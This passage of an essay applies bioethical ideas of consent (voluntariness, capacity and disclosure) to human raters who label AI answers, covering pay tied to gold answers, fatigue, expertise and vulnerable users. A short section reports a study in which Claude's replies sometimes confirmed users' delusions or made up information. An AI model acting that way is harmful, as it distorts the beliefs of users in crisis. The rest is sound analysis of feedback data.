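Consent can still affect what a dataset shows, because it determines whose judgments are in it. Suppose that 20% of users opt out, and that 70% of them prefer short answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. Across all users, 46% prefer short answers, but only 40% of those in the company's data do. Even if every judgment in the data is free, capable, informed and sincere, the company will underestimate how many of its users want short answers. It should not override the opt-outs to fix this, but it could invite a random sample of users to take a separate survey, and check whether those who accept differ from those who decline.

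## Voluntariness: whose judgment the label records

A judgment is voluntary when nobody else controls it. If a supervisor tells a rater to pick the longer of two poems or lose her job, she picks the longer one even if she prefers the other, and the label records what the supervisor wants. Most influences on raters are milder, such as pay, training, instructions and having their work scored. Without some instruction, a rater wouldn't know what she was judging. It is hard to tell which of these influences help her express her judgment and which replace it.

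### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Faden and Beauchamp place influences on a continuum, from those that leave a person in control to those that take control away. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, describes their scheme as the predominant one in bioethics. Persuasion, at one end, works through reasons and arguments, while coercion, at the other, works through a threat of harm that the person cannot resist. Everything in between counts as manipulation, including incentives, flattery, deception, slanted information and threats that a person could resist. On this account, whether manipulation undermines autonomy depends on how hard it is to resist and how much it interferes with the person's understanding.

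Suppose a rater changes her label after a colleague points out that one answer cites a court case that doesn't exist. He has persuaded her, and the new label is still her own judgment. If an employer threatens to close her account unless she favors the company's model, and she can't afford to lose the work, the employer is coercing her. If the employer falsely tells her that experts prefer the left answer, the employer is manipulating her.

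Blumenthal-Barby objects that the middle category is too broad, since it counts a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture as a manipulator. Asking how hard an influence is to resist also misses hidden influences, because people don't try to resist a cue they haven't noticed. Blumenthal-Barby would instead ask whether the influence blocks or burdens a person's options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and what the person thinks of it. Hidden influences are a particular problem for developers, because raters can report a threat but not a cue they didn't notice.

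Bioethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it clouds a person's judgment of the risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of cash in hand for a kidney, and adds that philosophers who have analyzed the notion find it less concerning than practitioners do. High pay might lead a rater to accept disturbing work too quickly, which bears on her consent to the job. But the pay doesn't give her a reason to choose A over B unless it depends on her choice.

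### Four tests for an involuntary decision

Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, offer a narrower account, based on the law of informed consent. They hold that a decision to join a study is involuntary only if someone else caused it by deliberately exerting influence they had no right to exert. They cite a case in which a man said hallucinated voices had told him to confess. The US Supreme Court upheld his confession because he had no evidence that the police had coerced him. They think a wife may tell her husband that she will leave unless he joins a trial that treats his drinking, but a doctor may not threaten to drop a patient who declines to join a study.

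Two of these tests have to change when the question is about evidence. Legitimacy no longer matters, because an employer may properly set standards for paid work and tell raters which answers to favor, but the raters' labels then aren't evidence of what they prefer.

The test of causation needs a different form. If a doctor threatens a patient who had already decided to join, Appelbaum and colleagues count her decision as voluntary, because the threat made no difference. But if the threat would have made her sign even if she hadn't wanted to join, her signature isn't evidence that she wanted to.

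The tests of origin and intention still help classify problems. Confusion comes from inside the rater, so it belongs under capacity. An accidental effect of the screen layout is a frame, and it can spoil a label even when no one controlled the rater.

### Hardship and the need for money

Many raters do the work because they need the money. Appelbaum and colleagues accept that poverty can profoundly influence a choice, but deny that it normally makes the choice involuntary. If it did, nobody poor could voluntarily decide whether to join a study. In *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized*, Josiassen, Xavier and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to psychiatric patients held against their will. The hospital bans belts, but patients still decide what to wear each day, and some can decide whether to give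 blood for research.

Others dispute this. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people without a decent alternative are forced to accept a bad offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, and some writers think his consent is involuntary. The encyclopedia counters that a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with nasty side effects has no decent alternative either, yet her doctor may surely give it to her. Attributing the poor man's situation to injustice doesn't settle the matter, since doctors could permissibly perform life-saving amputations on consenting victims of the 2010 Haiti earthquake, even where builders' neglect had contributed to the injuries.

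The psychiatrist Laura Weiss Roberts defends a more demanding idea, that people should be able to act on their authentic sense of what is good and right in their situation. Illness, culture and circumstances can limit this ability. Appelbaum and colleagues answer that no research team could apply such a standard. *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, by Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, discusses a newer objection to paying research participants, called "coercion as subjection". On this view, an offer can place people under another's will even if their consent remains valid.

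These disputes are mostly about whether a poor person's agreement to do the work is good enough. Whether her labels are valid is a narrower and easier question. Suppose two raters each get 25 cents whichever answer they choose, and one needs the money for rent while the other wants pocket money. The rent gives the first rater no reason to choose A over B, so her need doesn't spoil her labels. It becomes a problem when something she needs depends on her answer. Appelbaum and colleagues similarly warn that hardship can create the conditions for deliberate pressure.

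### Pay and control in rating work

Pay varies widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for lawyers, bankers, programmers and other professionals, whom platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit for AI companies. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earns between five and 25 US cents per task on five platforms. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Kenyan data labelers often earn just a few dollars a day. Much of this work is image labeling or content moderation rather than preference rating, but the same firms often sell both kinds of work.

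The most detailed figures for the United States come from the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers with 15 longer interviews. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.75 an hour. The union and its partner, the advocacy group TechEquity, are campaigning for better conditions, and people who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than other raters, so the figures are better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

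Control over future work may matter more than the hourly rate. The union lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems. Koebler writes that opaque algorithms largely manage the workforce. In Dawn's report, Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, says people who work long hours "might also not get paid". Workers in the US have sued Scale AI, one of the largest labeling companies, over unpaid work and other issues.

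Scale AI declined to comment on the lawsuits. It told the news agency AFP that it makes its pay bands clear, pays at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates, warns workers about sensitive content, and lets them stop a task whenever they choose. The claim about pay seems to conflict with Dawn's report that its subsidiary Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours, though the courts may establish more facts.

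Employers in data labeling also commonly mix in "gold" questions, whose answers they have already decided, and score workers on how often their answers match. OpenAI has reported a similar practice, screening InstructGPT raters for agreement with its researchers. Little is public about how often AI developers now tie pay or access to such scores, and the non-disclosure agreements that Koebler mentions make it harder to find out.

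### Guessing the employer's answer

Suppose a rater earns 50 cents if her choice matches the employer's and nothing if it doesn't. She prefers A but thinks there is an 80% chance that the employer chose B. Picking B earns her 40 cents on average and picking A earns 10, so an honest answer costs her 30 cents. In general the cost is

w × (2q - 1)

where w is the pay that depends on matching and q is her estimate of the probability that the employer chose the answer she doesn't prefer. If q is one half, honesty is free. The better she understands her employer's tastes, the more it costs her to disagree with them.

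If only one task in ten is a gold question and she can't tell which, the cost falls to three cents. But missing gold questions may also cost her the account. Suppose each miss raises her chance of losing it by one percentage point, and the account is worth ten weeks' pay at the union survey's medians, or $4,350. A miss then costs her $43.50 on average, so picking A costs her about $2.61 (43.50 × 0.1 × 0.6), far more than she earns from the task. Hardship therefore affects the labels, because a rater who depends on the account may not be able to afford to disagree, as one with savings and another job can.

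Now suppose that 60% of raters pick whatever they think the employer chose, and they all think it chose B. The other 40% answer for themselves and pick the answer they prefer 90% of the time. A rater who prefers B picks it 96% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9), and one who prefers A picks B 64% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio of a label for B is therefore 1.5, compared with 9 if all raters answered for themselves.

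A label for A keeps its full ratio of 9 because only raters who ignore the employer choose A. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the gold answers may therefore discard the best evidence of what raters prefer.

Keeping the scoring rule secret makes it harder to exploit but doesn't remove the incentive to try. A rater who doesn't know how her employer scores her has to guess, so her labels may follow rumors about what reviewers like.

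### When the employer's answer is the target

Guessing what the designers would say is desirable when the developer wants their judgment. If a company asks whether an answer breaks its policy on medical advice, a rater who works out what the policy team would say is doing her job. If she is right 80% of the time, her label has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the team's view, and paying her for matching the team's answers gives her a reason to study the policy.

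Even then she may find a shortcut. If the gold answers nearly always favor the response with a safety warning, she can score well by looking for warnings without reading the rest. Her labels will then be wrong in the cases the gold questions don't cover, which are the cases where the company needed her judgment.

On questions of fact, whose judgment should count depends on who knows more. A company that hires a specialist at $150 an hour presumably wants knowledge that its staff lack. If it scores her work against the staff's answers, it rewards her for matching those answers even when they are wrong.

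Paying raters for matching an expected answer is most harmful when the labels are meant to record the rater's own view, or the views of a community she belongs to. Suppose a developer asks which of two condolence messages is kinder, and scores raters against an answer that its staff chose. The labels will show how well raters can predict the staff's choice. The developer could still check raters' attention with a question that has an undisputed answer, such as which message mentions the funeral, and leave the question about kindness unscored.

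### Steering raters toward a rule

Developers can also influence raters without tying pay to particular answers. A training algorithm relies on an assumed rule for how people's values lead to their choices, so it draws the wrong conclusions about people who use a different rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to follow the assumed rule, whereas researchers have mostly tried to find rules that describe people better.

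The subjects compared paths in a simple delivery game, not chatbot answers. A vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One rule ranks paths by how many points they have collected so far, and the other by how little regret they have, where regret is how far a path's moves fall short of the best available.

The points rule and the regret rule can favor different paths. Suppose a vehicle starts eight moves from its destination. Path A takes it three moves in the wrong direction but picks up two coins, for a score of -1. Path B takes it three moves closer and scores -3. The points rule favors A because its score is higher. The regret rule favors B because the vehicle can then finish with at most 42 points (-3 - 5 + 50), compared with 38 after A, which leaves it 11 moves away (-1 - 11 + 50).

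In each of three studies, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered toward one of the rules. In the first, they showed each path's points or regret beside it, without telling anyone to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and had them practice with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" for the control group to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the others.

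| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward the points rule | Shift toward the regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39 (points), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, then gave them a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

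The researchers suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game. People in that control group were also already fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for a shift.

The question's wording had the weakest influence and was the hardest to use to move people toward a chosen rule. In a follow-up with ten people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted to move people toward a third rule, based on expected results, but the only significant shift was toward the regret rule. All the groups after the first study were small, and the significance tests compare individual labels, so the tests may overstate how far the results would hold for other people.

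### Clarification and control

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers taught every subject what each coin and move was worth. They could therefore check whether the algorithm had learned a goal that led to good play. Steering usually helped. But when they trained people in the points rule and tested them in the same game, the labels fitted the rule better while the algorithm learned a worse goal than it did from the control group. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering goals from that rule. So even when people follow the assumed rule more closely, the algorithm may not learn what they value, and with chatbots nobody has a list of the true values to check against.

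A case about consent helps distinguish clarification from control. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, imagines Betty, who has early cancer but feels well, and distrusts her doctor because he is black. The doctor knows she trusts white men from her church, so he has one of them, a nurse, ask her to take the medical evidence seriously. Kiener thinks Betty's consent is valid if she weighs the evidence and agrees to surgery because of it, even though the doctor exploited her prejudice. Her consent may not be valid if she agrees because she thinks the nurse wants her to. Kiener adds that pushing someone to consider evidence can also invalidate consent, for instance when a doctor makes some facts vivid and plays down others.

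An instruction clarifies the task when it defines the question but leaves the answer to the rater. Two raters who accept the instruction "By helpful we mean that the answer solves the user's problem" can still disagree about which answer solves it. If the instruction is "Choose the answer with more sources", they only have to count. A developer can test an instruction by asking whether two raters with opposite views would still give different labels after reading it. If they wouldn't, their labels record the instruction rather than their own judgment.

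By this test, asking about immediate outcomes is not control, but it does change what the label means. Someone who would take path B can truthfully say that path A has the better immediate outcome. Her answer is voluntary and correct, and it becomes misleading only if the developer records it as "prefers A".

Displaying a number is closer to control. A chatbot developer could do the same by showing the current reward model's score beside each answer. If raters followed those scores, the new reward model would be trained to reproduce the old one's scores. Training raters is the hardest to classify. Teaching a rater a rule may help her say what she already thinks, as a lesson in tasting helps someone describe a wine. But if the feedback marks every departure from the rule as an error, it pushes her toward a set answer as a gold answer does, except that her pay doesn't depend on matching it.

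Raters sometimes set aside their own judgment without anyone asking them to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and co-workers in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system changed those answers, sometimes to teach the system norms they thought it should have. Nobody controlled these people, so their labels are voluntary. The labels are evidence of how these people want an AI system to behave, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

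### What to record

Suppose raters are evenly split between A and B, but 60% of them follow the employer and choose B, as in the earlier example. Then 80% of labels favor B, and two raters chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Both figures would be the same if nobody followed the employer and 80% of raters preferred B, so the developer can't tell from the labels on this pair which of these happened. Evenly split raters who answered for themselves would agree only half the time, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would judge the labels given under pressure to be better.

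Asking people whether they felt pressure helps a little. *Voluntariness of Consent to Research: A Preliminary Empirical Investigation*, by Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, describes interviews with 88 participants in clinical trials at an American medical center. Thirty-one reported offers, three reported pressure and none reported threats. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, by Tiruneh, Yilma and colleagues (2024), found more reports of pressure among 338 parents in western Ethiopia who had taken part in surveys of child malnutrition. Only 56% described their participation as voluntary, while 29% had felt pressure and 15% said that the hope of medical benefit for their children had influenced them. Such questions can therefore detect some pressure, but Appelbaum and colleagues concede that they would have missed any influence their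 participants failed to recognize or report. A rater who fears losing her account has a reason not to report pressure.

A developer can, however, record the conditions under which raters worked. The record should include whether pay or access depends on the answer, who can reject work and on what grounds, and whether a rater can appeal. It should also include the exact question, the instructions, and anything else that was on the screen, as well as whether raters can skip a task or answer "neither", and what they lose by doing so. Scale AI's assurance that workers can stop a task at any time means more if they don't lose pay or future work by stopping.

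The developer should also track what happens to raters who disagree with the gold answers. If they have all lost their accounts within a month, the remaining raters have probably noticed that disagreeing puts their own accounts at risk.

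## Capacity: whether the person can make this judgment

A rater who is under no pressure may still be unable to judge the answers she sees. If she doesn't understand them or is too tired to compare them, her label is weak evidence of what she prefers. Doctors have long had to assess patients' capacity, and their methods adapt fairly well to raters.

### The four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso drew the usual account of capacity from American court cases. To have capacity, a patient must be able to understand what the doctor has told her, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about the options, and express a choice.

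*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses an amputation. She says she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has noticed that she is increasingly confused and seems depressed. On Appelbaum's approach, the doctor should ask her to describe her condition and the operation in her own words (understanding), to say what she believes will happen without it (appreciation), and to explain how she decided (reasoning). He should also notice whether she keeps reversing her choice. If she does well, her refusal stands even if he thinks it unwise, because he is assessing how she reached it.

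The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment turns this conversation into a structured interview of about 20 minutes. The interviewer adapts it to the patient's illness and scores her replies. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used it with 56 patients in Germany who were about to start treatment. The patients averaged 3.3 out of 6 for understanding, 3.5 out of 4 for appreciation and 4.8 out of 8 for reasoning. Many were unsure whether their cancer was curable.

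The abilities need separate scores because a person can lose one and keep the others. A depressed patient may correctly repeat that a treatment helps most people and still be certain that it can't help her. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reviews a study in which Grisso and Appelbaum used a forerunner of the MacArthur tool to interview 92 people in hospital with major depression. Twenty-two, or 24%, were impaired in at least one ability. Impaired appreciation was the most common problem, found in 11 patients. Only five had impaired understanding, so a test of understanding alone would have missed the other 17.

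### No pass mark

The interview has no total score and no validated cut-off. In another study that Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed, researchers tried several cut-offs on the scores of 35 depressed inpatients. Depending on the cut-off, between one and seven patients (2.9% to 20%) counted as impaired. The doctor in charge thought only one patient lacked capacity.

Doctors' unaided judgments are less reliable still. Appelbaum cites a study in which five physicians watched recorded assessments and agreed with a kappa of only 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving doctors specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46.

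A result also applies to only one decision. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024) points out that it doesn't show how well a patient makes treatment decisions in general. Capacity changes over time too. *Consent, decisional capacity and guardianship in mental health research* (Undurraga, Negussie and Wendler, 2023) describes a Chilean clinic for people with a first episode of psychosis, where staff wait until a few days before patients go home, when their capacity is at its best, to invite them to join a study.

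A developer likewise has no basis for certifying a rater as capable in general, because capacity can vary with the task and the time of day. Someone who judges jokes well in the morning may be unable to judge an answer about inheritance tax that evening.

### Emotion and values

Critics object that the four abilities leave out feeling. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, describe patients with damage to one part of the frontal lobes who keep their intellect but make disastrous everyday decisions because they can't use emotional cues. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, would add a fifth ability, which consists of having values, having access to them, weighing them, and acting on the result. They imagine a severely depressed patient who understands her options and can discuss them, and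 so might pass all four tests, but who doesn't care whether she lives or dies.

This criticism matters for labels about tone. A rater comparing two condolence messages can restate the difference, say who has died, and cite a rule from the guidelines without imagining how it would feel to receive either message.

But a test of feeling could exclude people for thinking in an unusual way. Hermann and colleagues report the worry that it would wrongly fail some autistic people, who may normally make decisions without much emotion. Harcarik and colleagues therefore require a substantial impairment that clinical science can explain as a dysfunction, so unusual values alone never count against a patient. Developers can't diagnose raters and shouldn't try to test their emotions, but they can ask why a rater preferred one condolence message and check whether her reason relates to the bereaved person.

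### Two answers about back pain

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her back has hurt since she lifted a heavy box three days ago, and that she looks after a toddler alone. Answer A recommends a week of bed rest. Answer B recommends gentle movement and tells her to get urgent help if she loses control of her bladder. A developer could use four questions to check a rater's capacity to compare these answers.

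| Ability | Question for the rater | A reply that shows the ability | A reply that raises doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | How do the answers differ? | "A says rest. B says keep moving, and gives a warning sign." | "They both say to rest." |
| Appreciation | What would each mean for this woman? | "She can't stay in bed with a toddler to look after." | "A week in bed sounds lovely." |
| Reasoning | Why is your choice better for her? | "B tells her when to get help." | "B has nicer formatting." |
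| Expressing a choice | Which do you choose? | "B", or "I can't separate them." | She keeps switching and can't say why. |

Appreciation changes most when we go from patients to raters. A patient applies the facts to herself, whereas a rater has to apply them to a stranger she knows only from a few lines of text. A user who asks about her own back is in the same position as the patient.

The rater doesn't have to work through these steps consciously. Harcarik and colleagues accept that people often decide automatically, as long as it is possible to reconstruct the basis for the decision afterward.

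She doesn't have to choose B either. She may pass all four tests and choose A because she believes that rest heals backs and thinks a relative could take the toddler. Doctors generally advise people with ordinary back pain to stay active, so her label is poor evidence of which advice is correct, but it is still good evidence of which advice she prefers. If the developer fails her for choosing A, he is testing agreement instead of capacity. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which doctors and researchers made the same mistake. They tended to judge a child competent when the child's decision matched their own view of the child's interests.

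### Expertise, attention and intelligence

The usual checks on raters measure attention rather than capacity. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI judges of long videos, one task in ten was a question with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded all ratings from anyone who got one wrong. This catches people who aren't reading, but a rater can pass and still be unable to follow the two answers about back pain.

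The patients with frontal damage show that intelligence isn't the same as capacity either. Expertise is closer, because some questions require it. A rater without medical training can say which advice she would find easier to follow, but may be unable to say which is safer. Even so, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes domain knowledge as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating AI answers. Candidates for its expert panels work through ambiguous cases, and the organizers examine how carefully they reason, not whether they reach the expected answer. This process is much closer to a capacity interview than asking a trivial question is.

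Capacity also differs from information. A rater who could follow an explanation of the warning sign, but never received one, has the capacity to judge and lacks the information.

### Tiredness and time limits

Raters can lose capacity as they work. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests that they had stopped considering each tweet. Working speed didn't reveal the problem, because the sharpest fall in agreement came after the students' pace had leveled off.

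Tiredness may not fully explain the decline, because the later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. The students also agreed almost perfectly (0.98) on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another, but much less (0.65) on those they labeled more than a day apart. They could not see one another's labels, but those working at the same time may have talked. Only three people labeled sentiment, so the study is better evidence that quality can decline over a long project than of how much it declines among chatbot raters.

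Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain may also change what raters favor. Suppose rested raters choose a blunt answer over a soothing one 60% of the time, and exhausted raters do so 40% of the time. If 70% of the labels come from exhausted raters, only 46% of all labels favor the blunt answer (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), so the majority favors the soothing one, the reverse of what rested raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this effect as a hypothesis to test, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less from preference ranking.

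Time limits vary widely. Raters for Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini, had as little as three minutes to check an answer, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by OSNews. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), human judges had two minutes per response and earned more by judging more pairs. This seems more likely to encourage speed than the careful work the researchers expected. People assessing AI-written legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026) were asked in its guide to try to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. They could skim documents of more than 100 pages and could not declare a tie.

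A quick label can still be thoughtful. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute on average to judge an item, then about five minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. A three-minute deadline therefore leaves time for a judgment but not for a full explanation, and without the explanation the developer can't tell whether the rater had a relevant reason. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges in seven languages, used a slower process. Before the annotators started, a project lead checked that they understood the task. They could choose a tie, and they wrote a reason for each verdict. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each example.

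### Answers beyond a rater's knowledge

Developers sometimes ask people to judge subjects they don't know. An internal Google training document used Bard's dosage advice for the blood pressure drug lisinopril as an example for raters to assess, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In some cases, the guidelines told raters to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search.

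Gemini raters could at first skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. In late 2024, the contractor GlobalLogic told them that Google no longer allowed this, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Android Authority quotes the new instruction to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand." This could work if the developer records which parts each rater understood. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a rating reflects an answer's grammar or the accuracy of its cardiology. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, summarizing a 2025 Guardian investigation, reports that raters without special expertise were checking answers on astrophysics and medical guidance.

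The problem grows as models improve, because their answers now often draw on more knowledge than their human judges have. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labeled 90 astronomy items using only paper abstracts. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.17), and every AI model's labels matched the professionals' slightly better than the non-expert's did. Vague instructions about when a question counts as "substantially resolved" probably explain some of the human disagreement. Agreement between the two most advanced models was much higher (kappa = 0.60), though that doesn't show that their labels were right.

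Specialists also rely on models when they work outside their specialty. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which they and an AI judge had scored a research report differently. They switched to the AI's verdict more often when the topic was close to their specialty than when it was within it. The AI may be right, but if an expert accepts a verdict she can't check, her label adds no independent evidence.

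Lay people and experts can differ even about emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared their ratings of chatbot replies. Two experts agreed closely with each other on how soothing a reply was (0.80), while the lay average agreed less well with the expert average (0.53). The experts agreed no better with each other on how far a reply endorsed the user's view (0.40) than lay people did with experts (0.41), so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain that disagreement. Lay ratings may still be the better evidence of what comforts users.

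One remedy is to ask raters only about the qualities they can judge. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people who rated health chatbots found accuracy hard to judge but were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. A developer could ask them which explanation is clearer and ask doctors which is correct. Raters can also judge work they couldn't have produced if the result is easy to check. For example, someone who can't write a program may still be able to check whether it runs.

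### Children and users in crisis

Developers choose their raters, but almost any user can press a thumbs-up button. The best figures on vulnerable users come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user's capacity was severely compromised, as in an acute crisis. In about one in 1,300 (0.076%), Claude's replies risked severely distorting the user's beliefs by confirming a delusion or making up information. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean roughly 300,000 and 76,000 conversations daily.

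The figures are rough because they come from an AI's reading of transcripts, not clinical interviews, and cover only one company's product. The categories don't include age or intoxication, so they can't show how many ratings come from children or intoxicated users. The figures also don't measure how much of the feedback comes from vulnerable users. That share may differ from their share of conversations, especially since Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates in potentially harmful conversations.

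Some users in the study came to believe that relatives or intelligence services were following them, and treated each confirmation from Claude as proof. A user like this understands Claude's reply but can't weigh it against other explanations of her situation, which is a failure of appreciation. Her thumbs-up is evidence that she welcomed the confirmation, but only very weak evidence that she would want it if she could weigh the alternatives.

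Distress alone is a less reliable sign of incapacity. Sommerlatte and colleagues interviewed cancer patients and found no significant association between MacArthur scores and anxiety or depression. The sample was small, and critics could argue that the MacArthur interview detects the effects of emotion poorly. Still, a grieving user may be the best judge of whether a reply was kind.

Hein and colleagues draw on a study of 161 young patients, which found that those aged 11.2 or older were generally competent to decide whether to join a clinical study and those aged 9.6 or younger were not. Such decisions usually come with explanations, time to think and a parent to talk to, and a child alone with a chatbot may have none of these. Hein and colleagues also warn that strong emotion can lead to more impulsive decisions. A nine-year-old can probably say which explanation of fractions she could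 follow, but she is much less likely to be able to judge which diet advice would be good for her.

Intoxication usually passes within hours. Appelbaum recommends treating temporary causes of incapacity, such as sedation or fever, before letting someone else decide for a patient, unless the decision is urgent. A company could wait until the next day to ask a user about a conversation, although it will rarely know that she was drunk.

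### Whether screening silences people

Children, people with mental illness and people with cognitive disabilities all have preferences that should count. If developers screen out these groups' judgments, models may serve them badly. Screening out inconsistent raters carries a similar risk, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that such raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of canceling out.

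Automatic filters would exclude many people by mistake. Suppose one in 300 conversations involves severe vulnerability, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 300,000 conversations, it would flag 900 correctly and 2,990 wrongly, so about 77% of its flags would be wrong.

A diagnosis would be a poor filter too. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 29% of psychiatric patients lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions, so most had it. Someone who can't make one judgment may also be able to make another. A user who believes her neighbors are spying on her can still report that an answer about train times was confusing. A developer can keep her rating of that answer and discount her rating of a conversation about the neighbors.

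Support can also restore capacity. The United Nations disability convention calls on states to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity, as Di Fazio and colleagues note. For raters, support could mean shorter answers, simpler wording or more time.

When support isn't enough, there are other ways to find out what people want. Hindmarch and colleagues describe a proposal to ask people who have recovered from depression how they would want doctors to treat a future episode. A developer could ask people who have come through a crisis which of two replies they would have wanted at the time. In an Ethiopian trial that Undurraga and colleagues describe, patients with capacity said in advance whether they would stay in the study if they lost capacity. Researchers enrolled patients who already lacked capacity only if a caregiver gave permission and the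 patient did not object.

These substitutes are imperfect. Undurraga and colleagues report that caregivers' priorities sometimes differ from patients', and people who have recovered can't speak for everyone who hasn't. Substitutes are also better at providing evidence than at replacing a vote. A confused rater loses nothing if a developer drops her label on a drug dose, but she loses her say if he drops her vote on whether a model may take sides in politics, even if her family can report what she would probably have chosen.

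## Adequate information: what the person must know and understand

A rater who is under no pressure and able to judge may still lack a fact that would change her mind. Suppose she compares two summaries of a medical study. She picks summary A because it reads better, unaware that it includes a result the study never reported. She would pick B if she knew, so her label shows which summary she liked but not which one she would want to rely on.

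### What doctors have to tell patients

Jerry Canterbury, an FBI clerk, ruptured a disk in his back in 1958 and later had surgery. His surgeon, William Spence, warned him and his mother only of possible "weakness". Spence later admitted that he had not been more specific because he didn't want to deter Canterbury from having the operation. After the operation and a fall from his hospital bed, Canterbury never regained full use of his legs. At the time, doctors generally had to tell patients only what other doctors would have told them. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know when deciding whether to have a treatment. The court ordered a new trial, but the jury found for Spence.

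The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for disclosure. The professional standard requires a doctor to mention whatever doctors in the field usually mention. The reasonable-person standard is the one from Canterbury's case. The individual standard requires the doctor to mention whatever this patient would find relevant, given her own idea of a good life, even if others think that idea unreasonable. A pianist, for example, may care about a slight numbness in the fingers that most patients would accept.

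For labels, the professional standard is the weakest of the three, because what labeling companies usually tell raters may have little to do with what raters need to know. The individual standard comes closest to what evidence requires, since a missing fact matters to a rater's label only if it would change her choice. But no developer can find out which facts matter to every rater on every task. A practical substitute is to test which facts change the labels of a sample of raters, and then tell everyone those facts. What raters would like to know is a poorer guide, because a rater may be curious about which company's model wrote each answer, and knowing could bias her.

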